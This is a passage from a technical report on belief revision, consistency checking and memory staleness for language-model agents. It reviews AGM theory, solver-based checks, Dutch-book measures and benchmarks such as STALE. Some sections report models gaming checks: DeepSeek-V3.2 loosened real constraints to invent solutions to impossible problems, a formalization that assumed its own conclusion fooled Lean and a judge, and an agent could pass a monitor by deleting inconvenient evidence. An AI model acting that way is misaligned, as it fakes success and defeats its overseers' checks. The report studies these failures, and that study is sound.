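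Using a base also avoids AGM's most disputed postulate, Recovery, which requires that an agent that gives up p by contraction and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. In one of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source later confirms that she did have a child. Recovery would make the reader believe in both the son and the daughter again, though those beliefs came from the novel. If the reader's base lists the son and the daughter as separate beliefs, giving up "she had a child" removes both, and adding it back doesn't restore them.

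Finally, an agent that stores its beliefs as a base can recover from a temporary contradiction. The only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it loses all record of its earlier beliefs. But there are many different inconsistent bases, so an agent can save the letter first, making its base {b1, b2, n}, and repair the base afterwards. This is useful because a message usually enters an agent's memory before anything checks it for conflicts.

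### A wrong record or a flooded warehouse

Suppose the agent accepts n and decides that the chairs are not in stock. The stock record may have been wrong all along, or the chairs may have been in stock on Wednesday morning, before a flood destroyed them. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), call the first kind of change *revision*, where an agent learns something new about a static world, and the second *update*, where the world has changed. They argue that the AGM postulates must be drastically modified to describe update.

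The two operations can give different results for the same words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a book has *since* been put there, it should not. We can see why by treating the agent's beliefs as a list of possible situations:

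- **Revision** keeps the situations that fit the news. Only "book, no magazine" remains.
- **Update** changes each situation just enough to make the news true. "Book, no magazine" stays as it is, and "magazine, no book" becomes "magazine and book". The agent no longer knows whether there is a magazine.

The difference mainly affects what the purchasing agent should conclude about other goods and about the past. If the record was always wrong, the agent should doubt the record's other entries and correct what it told Dana that morning. If the warehouse flooded, the record was accurate when the agent read it, but other goods in the same building may also be gone.

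The letter alone may not show which of these happened. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of an agent that believes a bird has a broken wing. If the agent then sees the bird flying, the wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the agent cannot tell which from this observation.

Adding a time to each statement removes much of the difference between revision and update. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that the world can change under revision as long as the truth of each statement stays fixed. For example, selling the chairs can make "the chairs are in stock" false, but it can't change whether "the chairs were in stock at 9:00 on Wednesday" is true. They show that if every statement includes a time, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update meets every requirement of AGM revision except that the agent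 be able to rank all situations against each other.

They also found a bias in update, which attributes an observation to the most recent change that could explain it. An agent that handled every surprise as an update would always conclude that something had just happened at the warehouse, even if its record had been wrong for months. Both theories also assume that an observation of n tells the agent only that it should believe n. A real letter might mention the flood or arrive from an unfamiliar address, and the agent would need that information to choose between the two readings.

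### When new information is wrong

Without a built-in exception, Success requires the agent to accept whatever it hears. An agent that gives in whenever a user insists would fully satisfy Success, and a later section examines this failure. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) defends the AGM postulates against real-world counterexamples by arguing that the postulates describe rational revision, so people who violate them are being irrational. But this doesn't answer the objection to Success, because rejecting a message from a known fraudster is rational.

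Non-prioritized revision drops the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions:

- **Semi-revision** adds the new statement to the base and then restores consistency by removing either the new statement or some old ones. From {b1, b2, n}, the agent can keep any two, which gives the same three views that the ATMS found.
- **Screened revision** protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. If "only Dana can approve larger purchases" is a core belief, an email claiming that the new intern can approve them has no effect.
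- **Selective revision** accepts part of the message. The agent might accept that no chairs will come before Monday without accepting that nothing at all will.

All of these need a way to judge credibility, so the agent's ordering must now rank the letter against b1 and b2, not just b1 against b2. A further risk is that if a core belief is false, screened revision will reject every true message that contradicts it.

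### When more news arrives

After one revision, the agent needs an ordering for the next, but AGM doesn't specify how to get it. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) shows that the AGM postulates therefore permit improper responses to sequences of observations. It treats the ordering as part of what the agent revises and proposes four more postulates for how it may change. Intuitively, accepting p may shift the situations in which p is true relative to those in which p is false, but it should not change the order within either group.

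This still leaves a lot of freedom. The table ranks three situations, with 0 for the one the agent considers most plausible. Almeida and Casals describe two ways to change the ranking. *Conservative* revision moves to the front only the most plausible situations in which n is true, and leaves the rest in their existing order. *Moderate* revision moves every situation in which n is true ahead of every situation in which it is false.

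| Situation | Before the letter | After conservative revision | After moderate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stock, fast delivery, chairs arrive Friday | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Out of stock, nothing before Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In stock, slow delivery, nothing before Monday | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both agents now believe that the chairs are out of stock. On Thursday, the warehouse confirms that they are in stock. The conservative agent picks the most plausible situation that fits this news, which is now the first row. It again expects the chairs on Friday and gives up n, even though nobody has withdrawn the letter. The moderate agent picks the last row and concludes that delivery is slow. The second answer seems better, but both agents have followed the AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl.

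In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher object to this permissiveness. They show that the combined postulates let an agent discard everything it has newly learned as soon as it hears something that contradicts its current beliefs, and they propose an additional postulate of independence. Camargo compares several ways to change a numerical ranking and favors one that ranks all the situations that fit the news ahead of the rest, as moderate revision does. Radical revision goes further and deletes the situations in which n is false. If the chairs did arrive on Friday after all, a radical agent would have no situation left that fits.

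Darwiche and Pearl's postulates may also be too strict. Under one of them, when a later message contradicts an earlier one, the agent must end up with the same beliefs as if it had received only the later one. Suppose the agent expected chairs and desks on Friday, and the supplier then wrote that neither would come before Monday. If the chairs arrive on Friday anyway, the agent must go back to expecting the desks on Friday too, even though the supplier's error about the chairs doesn't show that it was wrong about the desks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that opinions on these proposals still differ widely.

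### The cost of exact revision

According to Almeida and Casals, AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete. Every known exact method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case. To confirm that a belief follows from a revised set, a program may have to check every possible situation to make sure that none makes the set true and the belief false. Forty independent yes-or-no statements allow about 1.1 trillion situations.

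The usual solution is to approximate, for example with an anytime algorithm, which keeps improving its answer and can return the best one it has when the agent must act. Another option is to divide the beliefs into groups that share no basic statements and revise only the groups that the new information concerns. The letter would then affect the agent's beliefs about deliveries but not its belief about Dana's phone number. This approach also rules out the agent that forgets everything.

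With either shortcut, some of AGM's guarantees may no longer hold. Almeida and Casals say the relationship between approximation and soundness is poorly understood, and warn that local changes can produce hidden conflicts elsewhere. For example, the agent might group its calendar separately from its deliveries, even though both depend on the date. It may then resolve the conflict over the chairs and still expect to assemble them on Friday.

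### Contradictions that may be reasonable to keep

AGM assumes that a rational agent removes every contradiction. Makinson himself had published an argument against this assumption, the preface paradox (1965), twenty years before the theory appeared. In the paradox, an author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains some mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

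An agent with a large memory is in the same position. Suppose it has 300 entries, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the agent should be about 95% confident that at least one is false. But if it adds "some entry in my memory is false" to its beliefs, it creates a contradiction. Deleting the new statement would remove the contradiction but leave the agent overconfident, while deleting one of the 300 entries would almost certainly discard a true belief.

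A common response is to reject the rule that an agent who believes each of several statements must also believe their conjunction. AGM cannot reject this rule, because Closure puts the conjunction into K. Another response is to replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence. An agent can coherently be 99% sure of each entry and 95% sure that at least one of them is wrong.

Degrees of confidence also explain why the chair example differs from the memory example. If several statements cannot all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. With only b1, b2 and n, at least one must have at least a one-in-three chance of being false. In the memory example, the doubt is spread over 301 statements, so the agent can reasonably be confident in each one. A small conflict set is therefore much stronger evidence than a large one that a particular belief needs attention.

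#### Containing a contradiction

Paraconsistent logics let an agent keep a contradiction without believing everything. In classical logic, we can get from a contradiction to any conclusion in two steps:

1. The chairs will arrive on Friday. Therefore, the chairs will arrive on Friday or Dana has approved a €5,000 sofa.
2. The chairs will not arrive on Friday. Therefore, Dana has approved a €5,000 sofa.

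The Logic of Paradox, a well-known paraconsistent logic, blocks the second step by letting a statement be true, false or both. If "the chairs will arrive on Friday" is both, the "or" sentence is true because its first half is true, even if the sofa claim is only false. The contradiction about the chairs therefore implies nothing about sofas.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer safely infer from "the chairs are in the north warehouse or the south warehouse" and "they are not in the north warehouse" that they are in the south one. Some other paraconsistent logics allow this inference when the statements involved are free of contradiction. None of these logics determines whether the agent should book an assembler for Friday.

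#### Measuring a contradiction

An agent that keeps some contradictions needs to know which ones matter most. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of inconsistency, and three simple ones give different results for the examples so far. The middle column adds the carrier's notice that the chairs will arrive on Friday, which directly conflicts with n.

| Measure | b1, b2 and n | With the carrier's notice | 300 entries and "some entry is false" |
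|---|---|---|---|
| Number of smallest conflict sets | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest statements to remove | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest confidence the agent could have in every statement at once | 67% | 50% | 99.7% |

Unlike the first two measures, the third distinguishes the conflict over the chairs from the harmless one about memory, because it accounts for how many statements share the doubt.

We can also divide the blame among statements by splitting one point equally among the members of each conflict set. With the carrier's notice included, b1 and b2 get 1/3 each, the notice gets 1/2, and n gets 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. Removing n would resolve both conflicts, but this is not evidence that n is false. The carrier may have generated its notice from the same faulty stock record, in which case n is the only correct statement of the three that bear directly on Friday's delivery.

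#### The case for removing it

Even a contained contradiction about the chairs can cause trouble when the agent acts. One part of the agent may read b3 and book an assembler for Friday while another reads n and tells Dana to expect the chairs on Monday. Later conclusions can then build on both beliefs, leaving more to repair.

An unresolved contradiction also weakens the monitor. While b1, b2 and n all remain, a solver will report inconsistency whether or not a second, unrelated contradiction has appeared, so the monitor will miss the new one unless it also looks for separate conflict sets.

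These reasons favor removing small contradictions before the agent acts on them, while still accepting that its memory contains some errors. The agent can accept n, suspend both b1 and b2, and immediately warn Dana about c2 without first deciding which belief was false. The theory of intentions covers what it should then do about the commitment itself.

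## Checking a language model's answers against each other

Belief revision assumes that an agent's beliefs are already sentences of logic. A language model's answers are in prose, so a program has to translate them into logic before a solver can compare them. Salla and colleagues, who used bundles of related questions to show how often a model's answers contradict each other, built their method around this translation.

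### From answers to formulas

The model receives a set of premises, called a case file, and about five questions on it. It answers each question with one of three labels: "entailed" (the premises prove the statement), "contradicted" (they refute it) or "unknown" (they do neither). The model then turns each answer into a formula. For a statement χ, "entailed" becomes χ, "contradicted" becomes ¬χ, and "unknown" produces no formula. Salla and colleagues call these formulas commitments, but in this report's terms they are beliefs.

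After t questions, the model's belief state is

B_t = φ(P) ∧ ψ(q₁, a₁) ∧ … ∧ ψ(q_t, a_t)

Here φ(P) is the premises in logical form, and ψ(qᵢ, aᵢ) is the formula for answer aᵢ to question qᵢ. After each answer, a solver checks whether B_t is satisfiable and extracts a conflict set if it is not.

The model then receives the conflict set and proposes a repair. It can change its latest label, weaken the latest formula by dropping any part that goes beyond the question, or retract earlier answers in the conflict set. The solver accepts a repair only if it makes the belief state satisfiable. Among acceptable repairs, the method picks the one that retracts the fewest earlier answers, in the spirit of minimal change. It breaks ties by keeping the current label, and then by choosing the simplest formula. If two attempts fail, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

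Suppose the case file for the chairs has two premises. The supplier will deliver nothing before Monday (n), and if the chairs are in stock (b1) and stocked items take two days (b2), the supplier will deliver something before Monday:

φ(P) = n ∧ ((b1 ∧ b2) → ¬n)

| Question | Model's answer | Formula added | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the supplier deliver nothing before Monday? | Entailed | n | Yes |
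| Are the chairs in stock? | Entailed | b1 | Yes, if b2 is false |
| Do stocked items arrive in two days? | Entailed | b2 | No |

To find the conflict set, we can use deletion filtering, which Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, describes as the simplest method of its kind. It removes one formula at a time and leaves it out for good if the rest still clash:

1. Without the first answer, the formulas still clash, because n is also a premise. The first answer stays out.
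2. Without b1, the rest are satisfiable, so b1 goes back in.
3. Without b2, the rest are satisfiable, so b2 goes back in.

The conflict set is {b1, b2}. The method changes the third answer to "unknown" because this retracts no earlier answers, whereas keeping it would mean retracting the second.

The answers are now consistent, but the second is still wrong. The premises show that b1 and b2 cannot both be true but don't prove either, so the correct label for both is "unknown". If we had asked about delivery times before stock, the method would have kept b2 and dropped b1. Its preference for earlier answers is the opposite of AGM's Success postulate, which gives priority to new information. That preference makes some sense here because the new item is only the model's latest answer, not outside information, but being given first doesn't make an answer more reliable.

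The check also misses the inconsistency when a model answers "unknown" to a statement that follows from its other answers. Suppose a different case file says nothing about the letter, and the model answers "entailed" for b1 and b2 but "unknown" when asked whether the chairs will arrive on Friday. The third statement follows from the first two, but the solver finds no problem because "unknown" adds no formula.

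### What checking and repair each add

The benchmark has 390 case files: 120 are relational puzzles, 100 concern times and capacities, 80 concern policies, and 90 deliberately leave out information. Salla and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and ran their full set of methods on five of them. They measured accuracy, running time relative to answering each question directly, the share of answer sets that were satisfiable, and how many answers per set would have to change to make it satisfiable.

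The headline rise in consistent sets, from 0.56 to 0.94, is DeepSeek-R1's. The average over the five models is slightly lower.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Changes needed per set | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, checking only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1, checking and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |
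| Five models, direct answers | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Five models, checking only | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Five models, repair without the conflict set | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.42 |
| Five models, repair with the conflict set | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 1.51 |

"Checking only" replaces a clashing answer with "unknown". On average, this accounts for 32 of the 39 percentage points gained. Repair adds the other 7, including 3 from showing the model the conflict set. Repair matters more for accuracy because it can replace a wrong answer with a right one instead of withdrawing it. Both are faster than majority voting over 20 samples, which took about 2.6 to 2.8 times as long as direct answers.

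Some of these figures are hard to explain. If every clashing answer becomes "unknown", the final set should always be satisfiable, yet 16% of sets fail after checking. Solver timeouts and bad translations may be responsible, but Salla and colleagues don't break the failures down. They also state that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changes. In a lighter test, checking raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%. Making a set consistent this way changes at least one of its five or so answers to "unknown", so the share of such answers should have risen by about 6 points, but it rose only from 18% to 19%. Both figures can be right only if the model answered "unknown" less often elsewhere.

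Salla and colleagues also state at first that solvers verified all the correct labels, but later describe solver validation for a sample of only 50 case files. The solver agreed with the human annotators on all 50. For the other 340, they rely on agreement among three annotators, which was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This discrepancy affects the accuracy figures more than the consistency figures, because satisfiability doesn't depend on the labels.

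### Returning the conflict to the agent

The same kind of check can run before an agent acts. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated city where three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts. Each turn, an agent privately records its beliefs about its location, its supplies and the districts' needs. The system translates these beliefs into answer set programming, a language in which a solver looks for a set of conclusions that fits all the given facts and rules. Rules can hold by default until an exception is found, much as in Doyle's system.

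If the solver, Clingo, finds a contradiction, the system uses binary search to narrow it down to a minimal conflicting set. A language model explains this set in plain language, and the agent has up to three attempts to rewrite its beliefs. Unlike the method of Salla and colleagues, this one has no rule for preferring some repairs over others, so the agent chooses what to give up.

The results were mixed. GPT-4o did well with or without the written beliefs, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse when Kostka and Chudziak added them to a module for predicting what the other agents would do. All five models were from 2024 or earlier. The experiment measured the health of the districts rather than the number of contradictions. It also always switched the written beliefs and the solver on together, so it can't show what the solver contributed.

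Sarkar's experiment is better evidence that the content of the feedback matters. It used 77 puzzles and planning problems, 14 of which had no solution. A model translated each problem for Clingo and could revise its translation if the solver found no answer. When the feedback said only that there was no answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 loosened real constraints until it had a false solution to 11 of the 14 impossible problems. When the feedback included the conflict set and an instruction to leave correct constraints alone, it produced a false solution to only one. It had invented no solutions when asked for answers directly, so the uninformative error message seems to have caused the false solutions.

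The sample is small, and the stronger model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, invented no solutions with either kind of feedback. Still, if the monitor tells the purchasing agent only that its beliefs are inconsistent, the agent can pass the next check by deleting the supplier's letter.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Many of an agent's beliefs come in degrees, and a solver that only handles true and false cannot compare them. Probabilities have their own consistency test, based on betting. Suppose the purchasing agent gives b1 a probability of 90%, b2 90% and n 80%. It should then be willing to pay €0.90, €0.90 and €0.80 for three tickets that each pay €1 if the corresponding statement is true. The tickets cost €2.60 in total, but b1, b2 and n cannot all be true, so at most two tickets pay out and the agent loses at least €0.60.

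A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities fit no probability distribution. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked as a measure of inconsistency:

ℓ(p) = max over stakes s with Σ|sᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes ω of Σ sᵢ(Iᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ]

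Here pᵢ is the stated probability of statement i, and Iᵢ(ω) is 1 if the statement is true in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the statement. For the chairs, the best strategy is to bet a third of a unit against each statement, which guarantees a profit of 0.20. The smallest shift that could make the probabilities consistent is also 0.20. Lowering each by 20 points gives 70%, 70% and 60%, which add up to 200%, the most that three statements can reach if they can't all be true.

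Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks. For each stock and date, they asked 14 related questions, each in a fresh session, such as how likely the return was to fall within a given range. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost as much as in the chair example. Asking GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of its answers were the same every time. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its probabilities less consistent.

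Asking all 14 questions together nearly eliminated the inconsistency for this model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about future events. Across separate chats, three models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. They attribute the difference to separate chats having no lasting shared record, and recommend that agents carry an explicit belief state from one conversation to the next.

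If the monitor asks all its questions at once, the model can make its answers fit together, and the monitor may miss a conflict between probabilities that the agent gave in separate sessions. If the monitor asks them separately, it has to make sure the questions are comparable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model the same role throughout, since it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles. Neither way of asking shows whether the agent's decisions follow its stated probabilities.

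### When the translation is wrong

A solver reasons correctly about the formulas it receives, but it can't check whether they mean the same as the original text. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for a correct translation. A formula is *sound* if it allows only what the user intended, and *complete* if it allows everything the user intended. An incomplete formula is too strict and can create a contradiction, while an unsound formula is too loose and can hide one.

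| Original text | Faulty translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked items *usually* arrive in two days | Stocked items *always* arrive in two days | Creates a contradiction with b1 and n |
| Nothing will come before Monday | The *desks* will not come before Monday | Hides the contradiction with b1 and b2 |
| The chairs arrive on Friday; the chairs do not arrive on Friday | arrives(chairs, Friday); ¬arrive(chairs, Friday) | Hides the contradiction, because the solver treats "arrives" and "arrive" as unrelated |

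*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists the error in the last row among common translation mistakes, with "like" and "likes" as its example. Sarkar points out that an invented constraint can make a solvable problem unsatisfiable, and that the solver then gives the same verdict as it would for a problem with no solution. If the translation drops a constraint, the solver may return an answer, and nothing prompts the model to recheck the translation.

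Salla and colleagues checked some of their translations by hand and found 91% to 95% correct, depending on the domain. They give the sample size as 100, but the counts in their table add up to 160. If about 93% of individual answers are translated correctly and errors are independent, all five answers in a set will be translated correctly only about 70% of the time. They report that every error they found led to a cautious "unknown". That is plausible when the solver rejects a malformed formula, but some of the errors were missing parts. Leaving out part of a formula usually makes it easier to satisfy, so the solver could miss a contradiction.

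Some content is harder to translate than others. In Sarkar's study, Gemma 4 31B's first translations were good enough to solve every problem in six of the seven domains, but none in the seventh, scheduling. Repair with the conflict set raised the share of scheduling problems solved to only a third. These problems required counting across a whole roster, for example to limit each worker's shifts. The purchasing agent's daily spending limit also depends on a total, which is another reason to have the harness calculate that total.

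A wrong translation can also look consistent. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion. Lean accepted the proof, and another model, used as a judge, did not detect the error. GPT-5 more often invented premises while trying to complete a proof. Of 105 such cases, the judge classified 12 as introducing a contradiction.

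One partial remedy is to translate in both directions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) turn a rule into a formula, the formula back into prose, and that prose into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, and used a separate language model to measure how far each prose version had drifted in meaning from the original rule. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as those that passed.

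Amrollahi and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because an error can persist through the round trip. Suppose the first translation turns "nothing before Monday" into a formula meaning "nothing until after Monday". Translating that formula back into prose gives "no deliveries until after Monday", which produces the same formula again. The solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent, and the agent wrongly rules out a Monday delivery.

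## Finding outdated beliefs in long-term memory

A solver can only find contradictions among the statements it receives. An agent that has worked for months may have thousands of entries in memory, and it reads only a few of them for each task. If it reads an old entry but not the one that replaced it, its beliefs may be consistent but out of date.

### Why old entries come back

Many agents look up memories by similarity. When one of these agents stores an entry, a separate model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software embeds it too and copies the closest entries into the context. The search ignores when each entry was stored. Suppose the purchasing agent stored "the supplier delivers stocked items in two days" last spring and "the supplier delivers stocked items in five days"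 in September. A question about delivery times matches both about equally well, so the older entry may come first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search with questions about 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

Similarity also can't reliably detect the conflict when the new entry arrives. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared stored facts with 22 contradictions and 32 restatements. On average, the contradictions were slightly more similar to the original facts than the restatements were (0.81 against 0.80, where 1 is the maximum). A contradiction can change a single word, such as "two days" to "five days", while a restatement may change most of the words. The sample is small, and Yadav's company makes a memory system that avoids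 similarity for this step.

Sorting the closest entries by date seems an easy solution, but Murshed found that it could make the answers worse. These are the results when Qwen2.5 14B answered from the retrieved entries:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46% | 56% | 96% |
| Similarity, then newest first | 93% | 33% | 96% |
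| New version overwrites old | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Sorting put the current version first but left the old one beside it, and without dates the model often chose the old one. Reversing the order of the same entries turned sorting's 23-point loss into a 14-point gain. A second model, GLM-4.6, did slightly better with sorting than without it. Showing the dates solved most of the problem for both models, provided the dates were right.

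Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of showing a model an outdated fact alongside its replacement. They gave two models four numbered statements per question, always including the newest version of the relevant fact, and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. Age may not be the only cause of the drop, because the newer facts were invented, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older ones often matched what the models had learned in training.

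Overwriting removes the competing version, but the system has to recognize that two entries concern the same fact. A method that matched exact names ranked the current version first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time after Murshed replaced full names in later entries with short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Overwriting also deletes the history, so a mistaken match can't be undone. Graphiti, a memory system that developers already use, marks old facts as invalid instead. In Murshed's test it correctly marked 157 of 179, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked the current version first for only 35% of questions. This rose to 83% when Murshed changed the search to use them.

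An agent could avoid retrieval by keeping its whole history in the context, as long as it fits. Patel (2026) found in *Supersede* that GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about changed facts correctly this way, but only 77% when it had to maintain a limited memory of its own.

### Changes that nobody announces

In most of these tests, the new entry plainly states a new value for the old fact. People often mention a change only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call the result an implicit conflict. Let m_o be an old message that supports a belief v, m_n a newer message, and K general knowledge about the world. An implicit conflict has to meet two conditions:

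1. m_n ⊨_K ¬v: given K, the new message implies that v no longer holds.
2. No message after m_o, including m_n, explicitly denies or corrects v or marks it as outdated.

In a *co-referential* conflict (Type I), both messages concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a new lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict (Type II), a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The message doesn't mention cycling, but the agent should stop recommending it for now.

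Both are updates rather than revisions, because the earlier message was true when the user wrote it. The new message contradicts the agent's belief that the earlier message still applies, not the earlier message itself.

Some of the examples don't meet the first condition. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be traveling. After such a message, an agent should check whether the user has moved.

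### Noticing, refusing and acting

STALE is also the name of Chao and colleagues' benchmark. It has 400 scenarios, half of each type, and asks three questions about each, for a total of 1,200. For the broken leg, they could be:

- **State resolution:** "Does the user still commute by cycling?" The model has to notice that the belief is outdated.
- **Premise resistance:** "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" It has to reject the assumption in the question.
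- **Implicit policy adaptation:** "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" It has to act on the injury without a reminder of either the bike or the leg.

Language models wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair of messages in a history of 50 conversations, mostly about unrelated matters. The histories average about 150,000 tokens (word pieces), roughly the length of a long novel. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. Most of its errors came from grading too strictly.

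The table gives the percentage of correct answers for co-referential conflicts before the slash and for propagated conflicts after it. LightMem is a memory system that uses GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| System | Notices the change | Rejects the premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
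| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model. On co-referential conflicts, it detected 92% of the changes but rejected only 30% of the false premises. A monitor that tested beliefs only with direct questions would miss most of these failures.

Whether the agent should reject the premise depends partly on how much it should trust the user. A request for a bike maintenance plan is some evidence that the user is cycling again, and under belief revision's Success postulate, the agent should accept this new information. Chao and colleagues set the dates so that the injury should still matter, but the model has to infer this. Asking about the leg might therefore be a good response, and the grading rules allow any answer that acknowledges the new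 situation.

LightMem's failures usually began before the question arrived. When the new message came in, the system recalled the old evidence among its top three entries in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only about 8 of those 242 old entries (3.3%) as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory. In one case, LightMem correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

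Chao and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, and each scenario contains only one change. Reported scores for later systems are much higher. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 90% on two groups of propagated conflicts with a Gemini model, but in a different setup. In that setup, one simple baseline scored 78% and 70% on the same groups, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on propagated conflicts in the original test.

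### Judging old entries when new ones arrive

Chao and colleagues' own remedy, CUPMEM, decides which old entries still hold when it stores new information, rather than leaving the choice until someone asks. It sorts memories into ten areas of a user's life, such as health, work and transport, and divides these into slots. Some slots, such as the current way of commuting, normally hold one value, while others can hold several. For the broken leg, it would work like this:

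1. **Extract the change.** A language model reads the new conversation and records the injury under health, with the sentence that supports it. If the same slot already has an entry, CUPMEM decides whether to refine or replace it.
2. **Search for dependent entries.** The model predicts which other areas a broken leg might affect, including transport. CUPMEM collects entries from the health slots, the predicted areas and a limited search of everything else. This brings up "cycles to work every day", although the new message didn't mention it.
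3. **Judge each old entry.** The model can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. Here it knows that cycling is no longer safe to assume, but not how the user will get to work instead.
4. **Restrict the answer.** When a question arrives, CUPMEM identifies what it presupposes and checks this against memory. It treats stale entries only as history and answers from those that are still active. A request for a bike maintenance plan therefore fails the check.

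A truth maintenance system finds the entries that depend on a changed entry by following recorded justifications. CUPMEM doesn't record justifications, so it relies on the model's common sense to guess which entries a change might affect.

With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It detected 91% of co-referential changes and 89% of propagated changes, and rejected 78% and 75% of the false premises, respectively. The rate at which it acted on a change unprompted improved much less, to 32% and 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no memory system, scored higher on this last measure.

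One likely reason accurate memory did not guarantee suitable advice is that an open request gives the fourth step little to check. "Suggest a commute plan" doesn't presuppose that the user cycles, so there is no false premise to block. Marking the commute as unknown may also lead to a vague answer, which the grader counts as wrong.

The remedy is also expensive, at about $0.37 per scenario compared with $0.02 for LightMem. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured about 90,600 tokens per test case for CUPMEM, compared with 12,500 for their own system, StateGraph. The remedy's fixed list of slots also suits a personal assistant better than a purchasing agent.

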